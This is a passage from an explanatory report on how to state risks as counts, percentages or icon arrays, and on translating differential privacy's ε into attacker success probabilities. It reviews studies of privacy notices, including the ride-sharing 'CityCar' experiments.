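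*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports a similar result for imaginary medicines. For three of the four medicines, people thought side effects were more likely after reading counts than after reading percentages. They also estimated their own risk to be well above the stated figure. The answer scale may explain part of this overestimate, because it accepted only whole percentages and two of the medicines had risks of 0.1% and 0.01%.

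Counts may therefore make a risk feel somewhat larger than percentages do. If so, the difference is probably smaller than the one between either format and 1 in X.

### Icon arrays

An icon array shows a count as a picture. For "5 out of 100", it might have 100 small figures, five of them coloured. The reader sees the affected and unaffected people together, which ought to make the denominator harder to ignore.

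Pighin and colleagues tested two ways of removing the 1-in-X effect. They first tried a verbal comparison, asking 81 patients to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar with 1 red and 199 white balls, or 5 red and 995 white. The risk of 1 in 200 still felt larger, with a rating of 3.7 compared with 3.1 for 5 in 1,000. They then showed an icon array to half of 192 adults. Those who didn't see it rated a risk of 1 in 10 at 7.4 and a risk of 10 in 100 at 5.6, while those who did rated them at 5.9 and 6.0.

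The statistics are weaker than the averages suggest. Pighin and colleagues found that the picture significantly changed the effect only because they used a one-tailed test, which counts a change in just one direction. Ancker and colleagues rate as moderate the evidence that icons make a 1-in-X risk seem smaller.

Pictures may help most when people find numbers hard. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer reported in 2009 that icon arrays helped older adults and students judge how much a treatment lowers a risk, including those with low numeracy. People often misjudge such reductions because of how others present the numbers. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (2012) cites the claim that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer by 25%. Without screening, 4 of 1,000 women die of the disease, and with screening 3 do. Two arrays of 1,000 icons would make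 it obvious that the 25% reduction means one fewer death per 1,000 women.

In *Too Worried to Judge* (2018), readers who saw icons rated the difficulty of information about breast cancer at 3.0, while those who read written counts rated it at 4.1. Icons also helped readers distinguish this risk from the different probability of disease in a second scenario, about high blood pressure. Those who saw icons gave the two probabilities average ratings of 3.9 and 5.2. Those who read counts gave them 4.4 and 4.9, which did not differ reliably.

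Ancker and colleagues found contradictory results on whether people remember a risk better from icons than from numbers, and on whether adding icons to a written count helps. Adding icons does not seem to change how large a count out of 100 feels, so a designer can include them for readers who want a picture, with little danger of alarming or reassuring the others.

The design of the picture matters. A row of five coloured figures, without the other 95, makes a risk of 5 in 100 seem larger than the number alone does. People remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks. They also more easily see which of several risks is largest when the coloured figures are grouped rather than scattered.

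### The reference class

People can find a number easy to read and still be unsure what it counts. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on about 3 in 10 days with this forecast. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. In the European cities, more people thought it would rain for 30% of the day, and others thought it would rain over 30% of the area.

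These people understood 30% but didn't know what it was a percentage of. Changing the forecast to "on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow" might have helped, but "3 out of 10" alone would not have.

Some of the apparent benefit of counts may come from saying what is being counted, which people tend to do when they write a count but often don't when they write a probability. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* (Neace, Michaud and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a puzzle about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

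Earlier studies had found that people made this mistake less often when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. But only the count version of the question had mentioned the 100 women. Neace and colleagues mentioned them in every version and gave the puzzle to 100 psychology students. The mistake was then about as common with counts (57%) as with percentages (56%).

In their second experiment, with 108 students, those who answered in counts now had to write each answer as "___ out of ___". Only 33% of them made the mistake, compared with 71% of those who answered in percentages, although both versions still mentioned the 100 women. Writing the total each time may have kept the group in mind. Neace and colleagues conclude from their five experiments that counts alone do not improve reasoning, but the second suggests that a count can help when it makes people think about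 the reference class.

Many medical statistics lack a reference class. *Communicating study results to our patients* illustrates Gigerenzer's argument with the example of a broken collarbone. A surgeon could truthfully tell a patient that an operation cuts the risk of the bone failing to heal by 79%, but the patient would not know what the 79% is a share of or how many people it affects. The same result means that the operation prevents one such failure for every nine patients who have it.

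The problem is harder for privacy risks because the right reference class is not always a group of people. In the tax survey, "25 out of 100" refers to people with a recorded "yes". For other risks, the chance comes from the random noise, and the count is out of hypothetical repetitions of the same analysis. One of the example notices in Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, warns of a leak "in 26 out of 50 cases" without explaining what a case is.

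### Changing the decision

In the best-known experiment on counts and decisions, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. When told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. The refusal rate was 41% among those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act.

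Slovic and colleagues thought that the count made the clinicians picture violent people, while the percentage stayed abstract. The result is striking because the clinicians dealt with such risks in their work. Experience may protect people from other effects of format. When Pighin and colleagues gave their malaria question to 56 hospital doctors, the average rating was 4.5 whether the risk was written as 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000.

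A privacy notice may not have as strong an effect as the report on Mr Jones, because a data leak is harder to picture than violence. Evidence on lay people's health decisions is also limited. Ancker and colleagues found only two usable comparisons of counts with percentages, and the two had conflicting results. They found three comparisons of 1 in X with other formats, and in two of these, 1 in X had a stronger influence on what people intended to do.

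People also don't always do what they say they intend to do. Most studies ask people what they would do, and few track what they did. Pighin (2023) noted that the earlier evidence on 1 in X and intentions came from hypothetical scenarios, in which a wrong choice has no consequences.

Which outcome a message mentions has a better-documented effect. People are less willing to accept a treatment when they read that 10% of patients will have side effects than when they read that 90% will not, and more willing to choose one when they read that 90% of patients will survive than when they read that 10% will die. Ancker and colleagues rate both findings as strong. A company that wants people's data therefore has an incentive to write "95 out of 100 people stay unidentified", while a campaigner against it has an incentive to write "5 out of 100 people are identified".

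### Rules for writing a single risk

This evidence supports four rules, some more firmly than others. The best-supported rule is to use the same denominator throughout, because people compare and calculate better when denominators match. Figures in the form "1 in X" are therefore a poor choice for comparisons, since their denominators differ whenever the risks do. They also make a risk feel larger, which is a reason to avoid them even for a single risk unless the writer means to alarm people.

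The third rule is to state both how many people are affected and how many are not. The support for this is indirect and comes from the framing experiments and the finding that pictures of only the affected people make a risk seem larger. The fourth rule is to name the reference class, which takes a few words and is worth doing with percentages too.

The tax survey shows what the rules change. In the 1-in-X format, the risk that a person really hid income is 1 in 4 after a recorded "yes" and 1 in 28 after a recorded "no". Under the four rules, the same information becomes:

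- Of every 100 people with a recorded "yes", 25 hid income and 75 did not.
- Of every 100 people with a recorded "no", about 4 hid income and 96 did not.

A reader can now compare the two risks at a glance, though the base rate is still missing. Health researchers have often shown the population average next to a personal risk. Ancker and colleagues list seven findings in which adding the average changed how large or worrying the risk seemed and seven in which it did not.

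## The school drug survey: turning epsilon into a probability

Expressing a privacy risk as a count requires first turning ε into a probability. *Towards Explaining Epsilon* (Mehner, Nuñez von Voigt and Tschorsch, 2021) does this with a story about a school that has surveyed its students about drugs. Parents may query the results through a system that adds Laplace noise to every answer. Eve hears that drug use is high in her son Bob's class and wants to know who the users are, so she asks for the average age of the drug users in the class.

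At ε = ln 3, the value from the tax survey, Eve's chance of finding out can be about 5, 13 or 75 out of 100, depending on what one assumes about her and the data.

### Eve's possible worlds

Mehner and colleagues took their method from Lee and Clifton's *How Much Is Enough?* (2011), which assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. In the school survey, Eve knows the ages of all 21 students in the class. She also knows that 20 of them use drugs, but not which student doesn't.

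Eve lists every version of the data that fits what she knows. Lee and Clifton call these versions possible worlds. There are 21, each with a different student as the one who does not use drugs. Eve starts out thinking they are equally likely, so a blind guess would be right 1 time in 21. If she did not know how many students used drugs, there would be about two million possible worlds, because each of the 21 students could be a user or not.

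The average age of the drug users differs slightly from world to world. The students are between 14 and 18, so swapping one for another changes the average of 20 ages by at most 4/20, or 0.2 years. When Eve sees the noisy average, she works out how likely each world was to produce it and picks the most likely one.

### Lee and Clifton's bound

Write a for the answer that Eve receives and w1 to wn for the possible worlds. Because she gave every world the same probability at the start, Bayes' rule reduces to

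P(w1 | a) = P(a | w1) / (P(a | w1) + P(a | w2) + … + P(a | wn))

Dividing the top and bottom by P(a | w1) gives

P(w1 | a) = 1 / (1 + P(a | w2)/P(a | w1) + … + P(a | wn)/P(a | w1))

Each of the n − 1 ratios compares how likely the answer is in another world with how likely it is in w1. Eve can be sure of w1 only if all the ratios are small, so a lower limit on the ratios limits how sure she can be.

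The noise provides that lower limit. Its average size is Δf/ε, where Δf is the most that one person can change the true result. The probability of Laplace noise shrinks by a factor of e each time the noise grows by its average size. If the true results in two worlds are at most Δv apart, the answer can be at most exp(ε·Δv/Δf) times as likely in one as in the other. No ratio can then be smaller than exp(−ε·Δv/Δf), and using this value for all n − 1 of them gives the bound:

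ρ ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−ε·Δv/Δf))

- ρ is the probability that Eve picks the right world.
- n is the number of possible worlds.
- Δv is the largest gap between the true results in any two of Eve's worlds.
- Δf, the sensitivity, is the largest change that one person could make to the result in any data the school might hold.

Mehner and colleagues assume that ages in the school's system can range from 0 to 25 and that a class may have only one student on record, whose age alone would determine the average. That makes Δf 25 years, while Δv is 0.2 years and n is 21. At ε = ln 3, the bound is 4.80%, compared with 4.76% for a blind guess. Eve learns almost nothing because the noise averages nearly 23 years and she is looking for a difference of 0.2 years, but that much noise also makes the average useless to the school.

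Bob shouldn't take much comfort from "5 out of 100", though, because it is the chance that Eve correctly names the one student who does not use drugs. Before she sent her query, she already had a probability of 20 in 21, or about 95%, that Bob uses them.

### Choosing epsilon from a risk

Lee and Clifton also used the bound in reverse, starting from the highest risk an organisation will accept and solving for ε. In their example, a school publishes statistics on three of four students. It leaves out the fourth, Terry, for having been on academic probation, and wants to hide who is missing. A blind guess at the missing student is right 1 time in 4, and the school will accept a risk of 1 in 3. To stay within that risk, the school can use an ε of at most 0.34 for the average school year, 0.38 for the average number of days absent and 1.62 for the median number of days absent. A value of ε that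 protects people well enough in one statistic may therefore be too large for another from the same dataset.

The bound can be stricter than necessary, because it treats every other world as if it were as far as possible from the right one. For the average school year, an exact calculation gives a risk still below 1 in 3 at ε = 0.5. *To Share or Not to Share* (Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal, 2023) cites 0.3829 as the value of ε that Lee and Clifton found appropriate. That value applies only to these four students, their average absences and a limit of 1 in 3.

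### The worst case

An organisation writing a notice rarely knows n or Δv, because both depend on what the attacker knows. Mehner and colleagues replaced them with the values that help an attacker most.

They began with the ages. If Δv equals Δf, two of Eve's worlds differ by as much as the noise is meant to hide, and the bound becomes 1/(1 + (n − 1)·e^−ε). In the story, this would require Bob to be 25 and the only student on record. It could more plausibly happen at a school that fitted its noise to a group of 20 students aged 14 to 18. The noise would then have to hide only a swap of one student for another, so Δf would be just 0.2 years. With 21 worlds and ε = ln 3, Eve's chance is then at most 1/(1 + 20/3), or 13%. Mehner and colleagues printed 11%, which Weiss and colleagues corrected.

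Δv can be larger than Δf, although Mehner and colleagues assume it never is. In Lee and Clifton's example, Δv is 3 days and Δf is 2.83 days, because exchanging one missing student for another changes two people's records. This can't happen if the possible worlds differ in only one person's data.

That is the case in the final simplification, which sets n to 2. With one possible world, Eve would already know everything, so two is the smallest number that leaves anything to protect. She might know every student's answer except Bob's, which is either yes or no. The bound becomes the worst-case risk:

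P = 1 / (1 + e^−ε)

At ε = ln 3, this is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%.

The formula also follows from the definition of differential privacy, without assuming Laplace noise. Eve starts at odds of 1 to 1 about Bob, and an output can multiply them by at most e^ε, which gives the same probability. Attackers reach this limit in randomised response, and 75% is also the share of true answers in the two-coin tax survey. With a noisy count, they fall slightly short of the limit. If Eve knew everyone else's answer and saw the number of drug users with Laplace noise at ε = ln 3, her best guess about Bob would be right about 71 times in 100, because some results fall between the two possible counts and favour neither strongly.

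| What Eve does not know | Right by blind guessing | Right after seeing the answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 21 students is drug-free, with realistic ages | 5 out of 100 | 5 out of 100 |
| Which of 21 students is drug-free, with worst-case ages | 5 out of 100 | 13 out of 100 |
| Whether Bob's answer is yes or no | 50 out of 100 | 75 out of 100 |

### The privacy leak

Eve would guess right 50 times by tossing a coin, so only 25 of the 75 correct guesses in the last row are due to the school's system. Mehner and colleagues therefore subtract the guessing probability, 1/n, from the risk and call the difference the privacy leak. This leak is 25 percentage points when n is 2 and about 8 points for the 21 students with worst-case ages.

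They then rescale the leak, because someone who starts at 50% can gain at most 50 percentage points. Dividing the leak by 1 − 1/n expresses it as a share of the gap between guessing and certainty. For n = 2, this share is 2P − 1, or 50% at ε = ln 3. In the two-coin survey, it equals the share of respondents whose first coin makes them tell the truth.

These are the worst-case figures for some common values of ε:

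| ε | Correct guesses out of 1,000 | Rescaled leak out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 525 | 50 |
| 1 | 731 | 462 |
| ln 3 | 750 | 500 |
| 2 | 881 | 762 |
| 3 | 953 | 905 |
| 5 | 993 | 987 |
| 7 | 999 | 998 |

The rescaled leak is not the probability that an attack succeeds, so anyone who uses it in a notice has to explain what the leak measures. Weiss and colleagues later showed 311 people leaks of this kind, written as counts.

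A formula that always starts at 50% also understates how much people can learn when ε is large. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer's probability can rise most if it starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = ln 3, the largest rise is from 37% to 63%, only slightly more than the 25 points from 50% to 75%. But at ε = 5, an output could take an observer from 8% to 92%, while someone who starts at 50% can't gain more than 50 points.

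### A test with 90 students

In February 2023, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues tested whether a probability helps people understand the protection. They told university students in Berlin the story of Eve and Bob, with ε set at ln 3. Each student read one of three explanations of differential privacy:

- Definition: any result is at most three times as likely as it would be if one student had given a different answer.
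- Risk: Bob has a privacy risk of 75%.
- Randomised response: the system stores Bob's true answer with a probability of 75%.

Every student also read about k-anonymity, an older technique used as a baseline for comparison. It removes or blurs details until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. With k = 4, Eve would see four 16-year-olds from Bob's class and could not tell which was Bob.

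The students rated how well they understood each kind of protection and then answered four test questions on it, such as what happens when the privacy parameter goes up. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues converted both results to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Explanation | Students | Felt understanding of differential privacy | Test score on differential privacy | Felt understanding of k-anonymity | Test score on k-anonymity |
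|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 33 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Risk | 27 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Randomised response | 30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Students who read about a risk or randomised response felt they understood much more than those who read the definition. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues prefer randomised response because that group rated differential privacy almost as highly as k-anonymity. This is weak evidence, because the risk and randomised response groups gave differential privacy nearly the same rating. The gap between differential privacy and k-anonymity was smaller in the randomised response group mainly because those students rated k-anonymity lower.

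The test scores were less encouraging, with only small, statistically insignificant differences between the three explanations. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues write that a score of about 0.5 could be achieved by guessing, but each question had three possible answers, so guessing would average 0.33. The students had understood something, though not much. The researchers also concede that their questions, which had to fit both techniques, may not have captured differential privacy well. Still, the students who saw a risk felt far more confident than those who saw the definition but knew only slightly more, if anything, which is a bad combination for someone deciding whether to hand over data.

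The general public would probably score lower than the 90 students, 66 of whom were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students spent an average of 35 minutes on the study. They were also more persistent than most participants, since only 93 of the 249 people who started answered the questions on both techniques.

When Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues asked which technique was better at preventing a data breach, the students who had read about a risk or randomised response tended to choose k-anonymity. The numbers may have misled them, because four identical-looking records suggest a risk of 1 in 4, which sounds much better than 75%. But the 75% assumes that Eve knows everything except Bob's answer, and the students who read it were not told that she would be right half the time by guessing.

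### Near certainty in the census

Worst-case figures become even harder to interpret when ε is large. The US Census Bureau reported a total ε of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data, the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) breaks this down into 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing units. At 19.61, under the worst-case formula, an attacker could be wrong as rarely as about three times in a billion. Americans who read a notice based on that figure would learn that the Bureau's noise gave them practically no protection, but the National Academies judged the protection people actually got "harder to know".

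The figure of 19.61 is part of the trouble. The Bureau used noise with a bell-shaped distribution, so no finite ε covers every possible output. To report an ε, it had to allow a tiny exception, called δ (delta), which it set at 1 in 10 billion. A smaller δ makes the reported ε larger, even though the noise stays the same.

In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) return to the Bureau's original guarantee. They consider an attacker who must decide which of two databases, differing in one person's record, produced the published tables. For a given rate of false alarms, they find the ordinary ε that would limit the attacker's hits as much as the original guarantee does. They get 4.25 for a false alarm rate of 1%, 2.94 for 5% and 3.18 for 10%.

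With these values, the formula that Terada and colleagues use implies that an attacker who raises a false alarm in 1 of 100 cases could detect at most about 70 of every 100 real ones. At 5 false alarms in 100, the limit rises to about 95. The attacker's worst-case errors go from about three in a billion to about five in a hundred, which is a huge correction but still leaves a weak guarantee.

Some researchers would rather report such success rates, or a number that converts directly into them, than ε and δ. Terada and colleagues describe a proposal by Gomez and others to publish a parameter called μ (mu), which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the bell curve of outputs with a person's record and the bell curve without it. At μ = 1, an attacker with a false alarm rate of 5% detects at most 26 of every 100 real cases. Terada and colleagues object that readers can't compare μ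 with published values of ε, and that it can overstate the risk when the noise isn't bell-shaped.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) questions whether one number is enough to describe the privacy guarantee. It applies several interpretations of differential privacy to the census and shows that the guarantee can depend on what an attacker is trying to infer.

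### Attackers who know less

Few real attackers know everything about a dataset except one fact. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, write that many organisations use settings at which the worst-case guarantee is "nearly vacuous", yet the best known attacks fail once the attacker knows a little less. They prove limits that take the difficulty of the attack into account. If an attacker would guess someone's secret with probability p without seeing the output, the chance of success after seeing it is at most

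e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

With ε = ln 3, this is 13% when p = 1/21, the same as for Eve with worst-case ages, and 75% when p = 1/2. Setting n to 2 therefore makes the attacker's task much easier, as well as simplifying the formula.

The difficulty of the guess matters most when ε is fairly large. At ε = 7, someone guessing a yes or a no can be right at most 999 times out of 1,000, while someone guessing a password that they had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing beforehand can be right only about once in 1,000. But at ε = 19.61, the limit for the password rises to 997 out of 1,000, so a difficult guess does not make every large ε safe.

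Swanberg and colleagues' result also covers attacks on many people at once, as long as the attacker's uncertainty about each person is independent of the others. They compared their limits with actual attacks on language models trained on personal information and passwords, and on tables with added noise. The risk depended heavily on how well the attacker could have guessed without the output.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, consider an attacker who wants to know whether a person's record is in a dataset. The attacker knows only that the dataset is a random half of some larger group, such as a hospital's patients. In one simulation with ε = 10, this attacker could be right at most about 53 times in 100, although the worst-case limit is above 99.99 in 100. The simulated datasets had only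 six records, and the result depends strongly on the data and the algorithm. In another simulation, with ε about 28.5, the limit for the same kind of attacker was about 89 in 100.

### The case for the worst case

An attacker can do harm without knowing almost the whole dataset. Ashena, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein (2021), in *Understanding ε for Differential Privacy in Differencing Attack Scenarios*, agree that Lee and Clifton's all-knowing attacker is unrealistic for large datasets, but they warn that data owners who consider only such attackers may feel too safe.

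In the example, Alice is a television company's only English-speaking female viewer in Austria. An employee who knows her wants to find out whether she watches a conservative news channel. He asks how many women watched it, then asks the same question leaving out English speakers in Austria. Without noise, the first count minus the second is 1 if Alice watched and 0 if she did not, so he can find out without knowing any other viewer's record.

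Noise makes this attack less reliable. If the company splits an ε of ln 3 equally between the two counts, an attacker using the method that Ashena and colleagues describe guesses right about 57 times in 100. At ε = 10, the attacker is right about 91 times in 100. In Lowy and colleagues' simulation with the same ε, the attacker was right at most about 53 times in 100. Both attackers are more realistic than the all-knowing one, so an organisation needs more than realism to choose which number to print.

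Swanberg and colleagues prove their limits for any given p, but nobody can guarantee p, which is the main reason for staying with the worst case. An organisation can't foresee what other data an attacker may hold, now or in ten years, and it can't take back a published statistic. Better attacks could undo the reassurance that people draw from today's failed ones, as Swanberg and colleagues point out, but the worst-case limit would still hold.

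Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) argue in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* that organisations still have to settle messy questions, such as how privacy losses add up and which datasets count as neighbours. The answers can greatly change the risk. For Google's pandemic reports on people's movements, the worst-case risk is 61 out of 100 for one measure on one day and 93 out of 100 for all of a day's measures. Simply adding up the daily privacy losses over a full month brings it to practically 100.

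The experts Dibia and colleagues interviewed wanted a privacy label to include interpretations of ε as well as empirical measures of privacy. Such a label could give the worst-case risk as a limit over a stated period, and the success rate of the best known attack as a measurement that may go out of date.

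## The ride-sharing notice: counts tested against percentages

Companies that use differential privacy usually describe it to customers in words, without giving ε or a risk calculated from it. Two research groups studied such descriptions before anyone compared counts with percentages.

### Notices without a number

*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with American crowd workers, people who do short tasks online for pay. In the first, participants imagined they had installed a health app. Some read a description of central or local differential privacy. The participants then decided which of 14 pieces of information, from height to drug use, the app's server could use.

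Local collection protects people better because the company never receives their true answers, so Xiong and colleagues expected people to share more under it. But when the descriptions only defined each method, people let the server use 54.0% of the items under central collection and 49.7% under local collection. They shared more under local collection only when the researchers explained the consequences, such as whether people have to trust the company. Participants who read about consequences also did better on comprehension questions.

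These participants were more attentive than most app users. The researchers repeated the description to anyone who failed a check question, and excluded anyone who failed it again at the end from the analysis.

Xiong and colleagues left out ε because they doubted that ordinary users could judge its value. They expected users to rely on experts, as they do with privacy policies. Few people read those policies, but experts often find faults in them, and some companies end up in court.

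For their 2021 study, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic texts, and condensed them into six typical ones. They then asked 1,208 crowd workers to imagine sharing their salary or their medical records. Most participants read one of the six descriptions, and the rest read none.

Some descriptions made people feel safer than they should. After reading that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", participants had 2.6 times the odds of believing that their data were safe from hackers, compared with participants who read no description. That belief would be correct under local collection but not central collection, and participants could not tell from any of the six descriptions which one the organisation used. None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share.

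A separate survey by the same researchers suggests that people care how large the risk is. Among participants who worried about hackers, some read that there was no risk of a hack, and others read that a hack was more likely than someone breaking into their bank account. Those told there was no risk had almost three times the odds of agreeing to share. Verbal notices leave out the size of the risk.

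In a 2017 experiment, Bullek and others did convey how strong the protection was, using a wheel of fortune for randomised response. A spin told people either to answer truthfully or to give a fixed answer, and they could correctly rank wheels by how well they protected privacy. But Xiong and colleagues report that when people could choose a wheel, 20% picked the least protective one, mainly because they wanted to answer truthfully. A notice that gives only the resulting risk would not make people feel they were being asked to lie.

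### Seven notices for one risk

Franzen and colleagues wrote notices of this kind in 2022 and tested them on 343 American crowd workers. The participants imagined being customers of a ride-sharing service called CityCar, whose app had begun sending the city's planning authority statistics about the places customers visited. They then saw a picture of a phone with a pop-up about differential privacy.

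One group saw a purely verbal notice that Xiong and colleagues had written to explain the consequences of central differential privacy. The other six groups saw a risk calculated with the worst-case formula at ε = 0.1, which gives 52.5%. Franzen and colleagues rounded this to 52%, or 26 out of 50. Rounding down was a small mistake, because the notice described the risk as "at most" this much.

Three of the notices used counts:

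- The count alone: "at most 26 out of 50 statistics will reveal whether you visited a location".
- The count with the opposite outcome, which added that the visit would stay hidden in 24 out of 50 statistics.
- The count with the risk before sharing, which added that guessing alone would reveal the visit in 25 out of 50, and called the difference marginal.

The other three had the same wording with percentages.

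The denominator of 50 was based on reviews of medical risk communication, which recommend small denominators, preferably multiples of ten, and warn against 1 as a numerator because of the 1-in-X effect. With a denominator of 10, the risk would have rounded to 5 out of 10, the same as a blind guess. The drawback of 50 is that the two formats also differed in the size of their numbers. Some readers saw 26 out of 50 and others saw 52%, so anyone who neglected the denominator would have thought the count described a smaller risk.

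Franzen and colleagues left out natural frequencies because they thought formats with two variables do not help explain differential privacy. This reason is weak because differential privacy limits how far an output can shift an observer's belief from a prior to a posterior, and showing what that limit means takes at least two numbers. Their own notices that include the risk before sharing give both the prior and the posterior.

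### Confidence and correct answers

After reading the notice, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had understood it, could assess their risk and had all the information they wanted. They then judged four statements true or false. One was about whether the planning authority was more or less likely to know of a hospital visit than if CityCar had handed over unprotected data.

| Notice | Participants | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 4) |
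|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal only | 48 | 5.60 | 1.79 |
| Count alone | 42 | 4.88 | 1.69 |
| Count with opposite outcome | 59 | 5.05 | 1.63 |
| Count with risk before sharing | 46 | 4.58 | 1.98 |
| Percentage alone | 46 | 5.07 | 1.61 |
| Percentage with opposite outcome | 57 | 5.11 | 1.88 |
| Percentage with risk before sharing | 45 | 4.99 | 1.58 |

The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the seven notices (p = 0.31). Across the three versions of each format, people who read counts averaged 1.76 correct answers, and people who read percentages averaged 1.70. Given how much individual scores varied, the true advantage of counts could be up to about a quarter of a question, or percentages could be slightly better.

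Notices that included the risk before sharing data had the best score among those using counts and the worst among those using percentages. This pattern may not reflect a real effect, because with seven groups of this size, chance alone would produce about as wide a gap between the best and worst scores.

People who read the verbal notice felt most confident that they understood it, though the difference was statistically significant only against the group that read the count including the risk before sharing. The verbal group did no better on the test, so Franzen and colleagues call its members overconfident. The other groups were overconfident too, because they all rated their understanding above the middle of the scale but scored less than the 2 points they could expect from guessing.

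The verbal notice also assured readers that their personal information "cannot be learned" from the published statistics and warned that a break-in at the company might expose it. The notices with numbers contained neither statement. People may have felt more confident because of the reassurance, rather than because they had no number to interpret.

The average score across all seven groups was 1.74. With 343 participants, bad luck is very unlikely to explain a score that far below 2, so some people must have held mistaken beliefs or answered in a biased way. Two of the four statements were always false, which would lower the score of anyone inclined to agree with whatever they read. One was that the authority "can determine" whether the participant had visited the city hospital. Someone who had just read that 26 out of 50 statistics "will reveal" such a visit had a good reason to answer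 "true".

### The numeracy findings

Franzen and colleagues also conclude that several of the notices put people with low numeracy at a disadvantage by leaving them more confident than their understanding justified. But the evidence for differences between notices is weak. The researchers fitted one statistical model to how well people felt they understood and another to correct answers, each with 48 effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 96 effects should look significant by chance, and only three did.

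Two of the three results concerned how well people felt they understood the notice when it showed the percentage along with the risk before sharing. The third was a low test score among people who cared little about privacy and saw only the count. Franzen and colleagues treat the third result as an isolated finding, and the other two deserve the same caution.

A simpler analysis in the appendix is more convincing. It found that people with lower numeracy felt they understood more (p < 0.001), while the corresponding analysis of correct answers found no significant link with numeracy. The test may have been too short and too confusing to reveal a difference in what people knew.

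### What the test left out

A number in a notice is meant to tell people how large their risk is, but none of the four statements was about the size of the risk. Someone who thought that "26 out of 50" meant a 5% risk could still have answered all four correctly. Franzen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They wanted the verbal group, which had no number to interpret, to be able to take the same test.

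The choice of ε made it even harder to find a difference between the formats. At ε = 0.1, the observer does only slightly better than a coin toss, which is difficult to convey in any format. At ε = 3, the worst-case risk would have been about 48 out of 50, compared with 25 out of 50 for guessing. Every notice also used the same ε, so participants never had to tell strong protection from weak.

The reference class was wrong in both formats. The formula means that at most 52.5% of an attacker's guesses are right, but "26 out of 50 statistics" suggests that 26 published figures expose the reader and the other 24 do not. Nearly all the attacker's correct guesses would also have been correct without the statistics, so saying that the statistics "reveal" the visit is misleading. Elsewhere in the paper, Franzen and colleagues describe the risk as 26 out of 50 "participants", which is yet another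 claim.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that adding a worst-case risk to a notice, as either a count or a percentage, probably does not make people much worse at answering general questions about differential privacy. It does not show that people understand the size of the risk equally well in both formats. None of the notices used natural frequencies, so the experiment provides no evidence about them.

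### From 53% to 22%

In 2024, Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth moved from wording to screen design in *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*. They knew of only two earlier studies that had told people how strong the protection was, Bullek's wheel and the 2022 notices. They used CityCar again, but its customers now had to decide whether to donate their location data for city planning.

In a preliminary study, 330 crowd workers each read one of six short explanations, three of which gave the risk of discovery as lower than 53%. The figure is again the worst-case risk at ε = 0.1, now rounded up. Of the 172 people who saw it, only 24 could give it afterwards, though 56 gave an answer between 45% and 55%.

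Several participants thought the risk was too high. One wrote that "it is not very comforting at 53% probability". They had attributed the whole 53% to donating, when the risk was already 50% before they donated.

Franzen and colleagues responded by changing the starting point to an assumed risk of 20% without a donation, which a donation at ε = 0.1 could raise to at most 22%. The new screens showed the two risks side by side, with the refuse button under the first and the donate button under the second. This improves on a single number because readers can see how much of the risk comes from their decision.

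The printed risk fell from 53% to 22% only because the researchers assumed a lower starting risk, while the protection stayed the same. An organisation that wants donations has an incentive to do the same. Two of the new designs partly dealt with this by letting people set the starting risk with a slider. The slider ran from quiet places to busy ones, because it is easier to guess that someone has been to a place most people visit.

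The sliders used percentages, because the 2022 experiment had found no significant difference between the formats. Counts remained only in icon arrays of 100 circles, with 20 coloured for the starting risk and two in a lighter shade for the increase. Franzen and colleagues explain the 20 circles as an attacker's correct guesses about whether someone had visited each of 100 places. This makes little sense for a yes-or-no question, since an attacker who was right only 20 times could reverse every answer and be right 80 times. The 20% makes more sense as the chance that the person visited a place, but that is a different reference class.

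In the main study, 378 crowd workers each saw one of five designs and decided whether to donate. They then tried to state the risk of donating, which was 22%, but the group that saw only words had to guess.

| Design | Participants | Chose to donate | Average risk given | Remembered their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 72 | 72% | 53% | 86% |
| Text with percentages | 82 | 67% | 48% | 92% |
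| Sliders | 77 | 71% | 50% | 86% |
| Icon arrays | 76 | 63% | 53% | 74% |
| Sliders and icon arrays | 71 | 72% | 48% | 87% |

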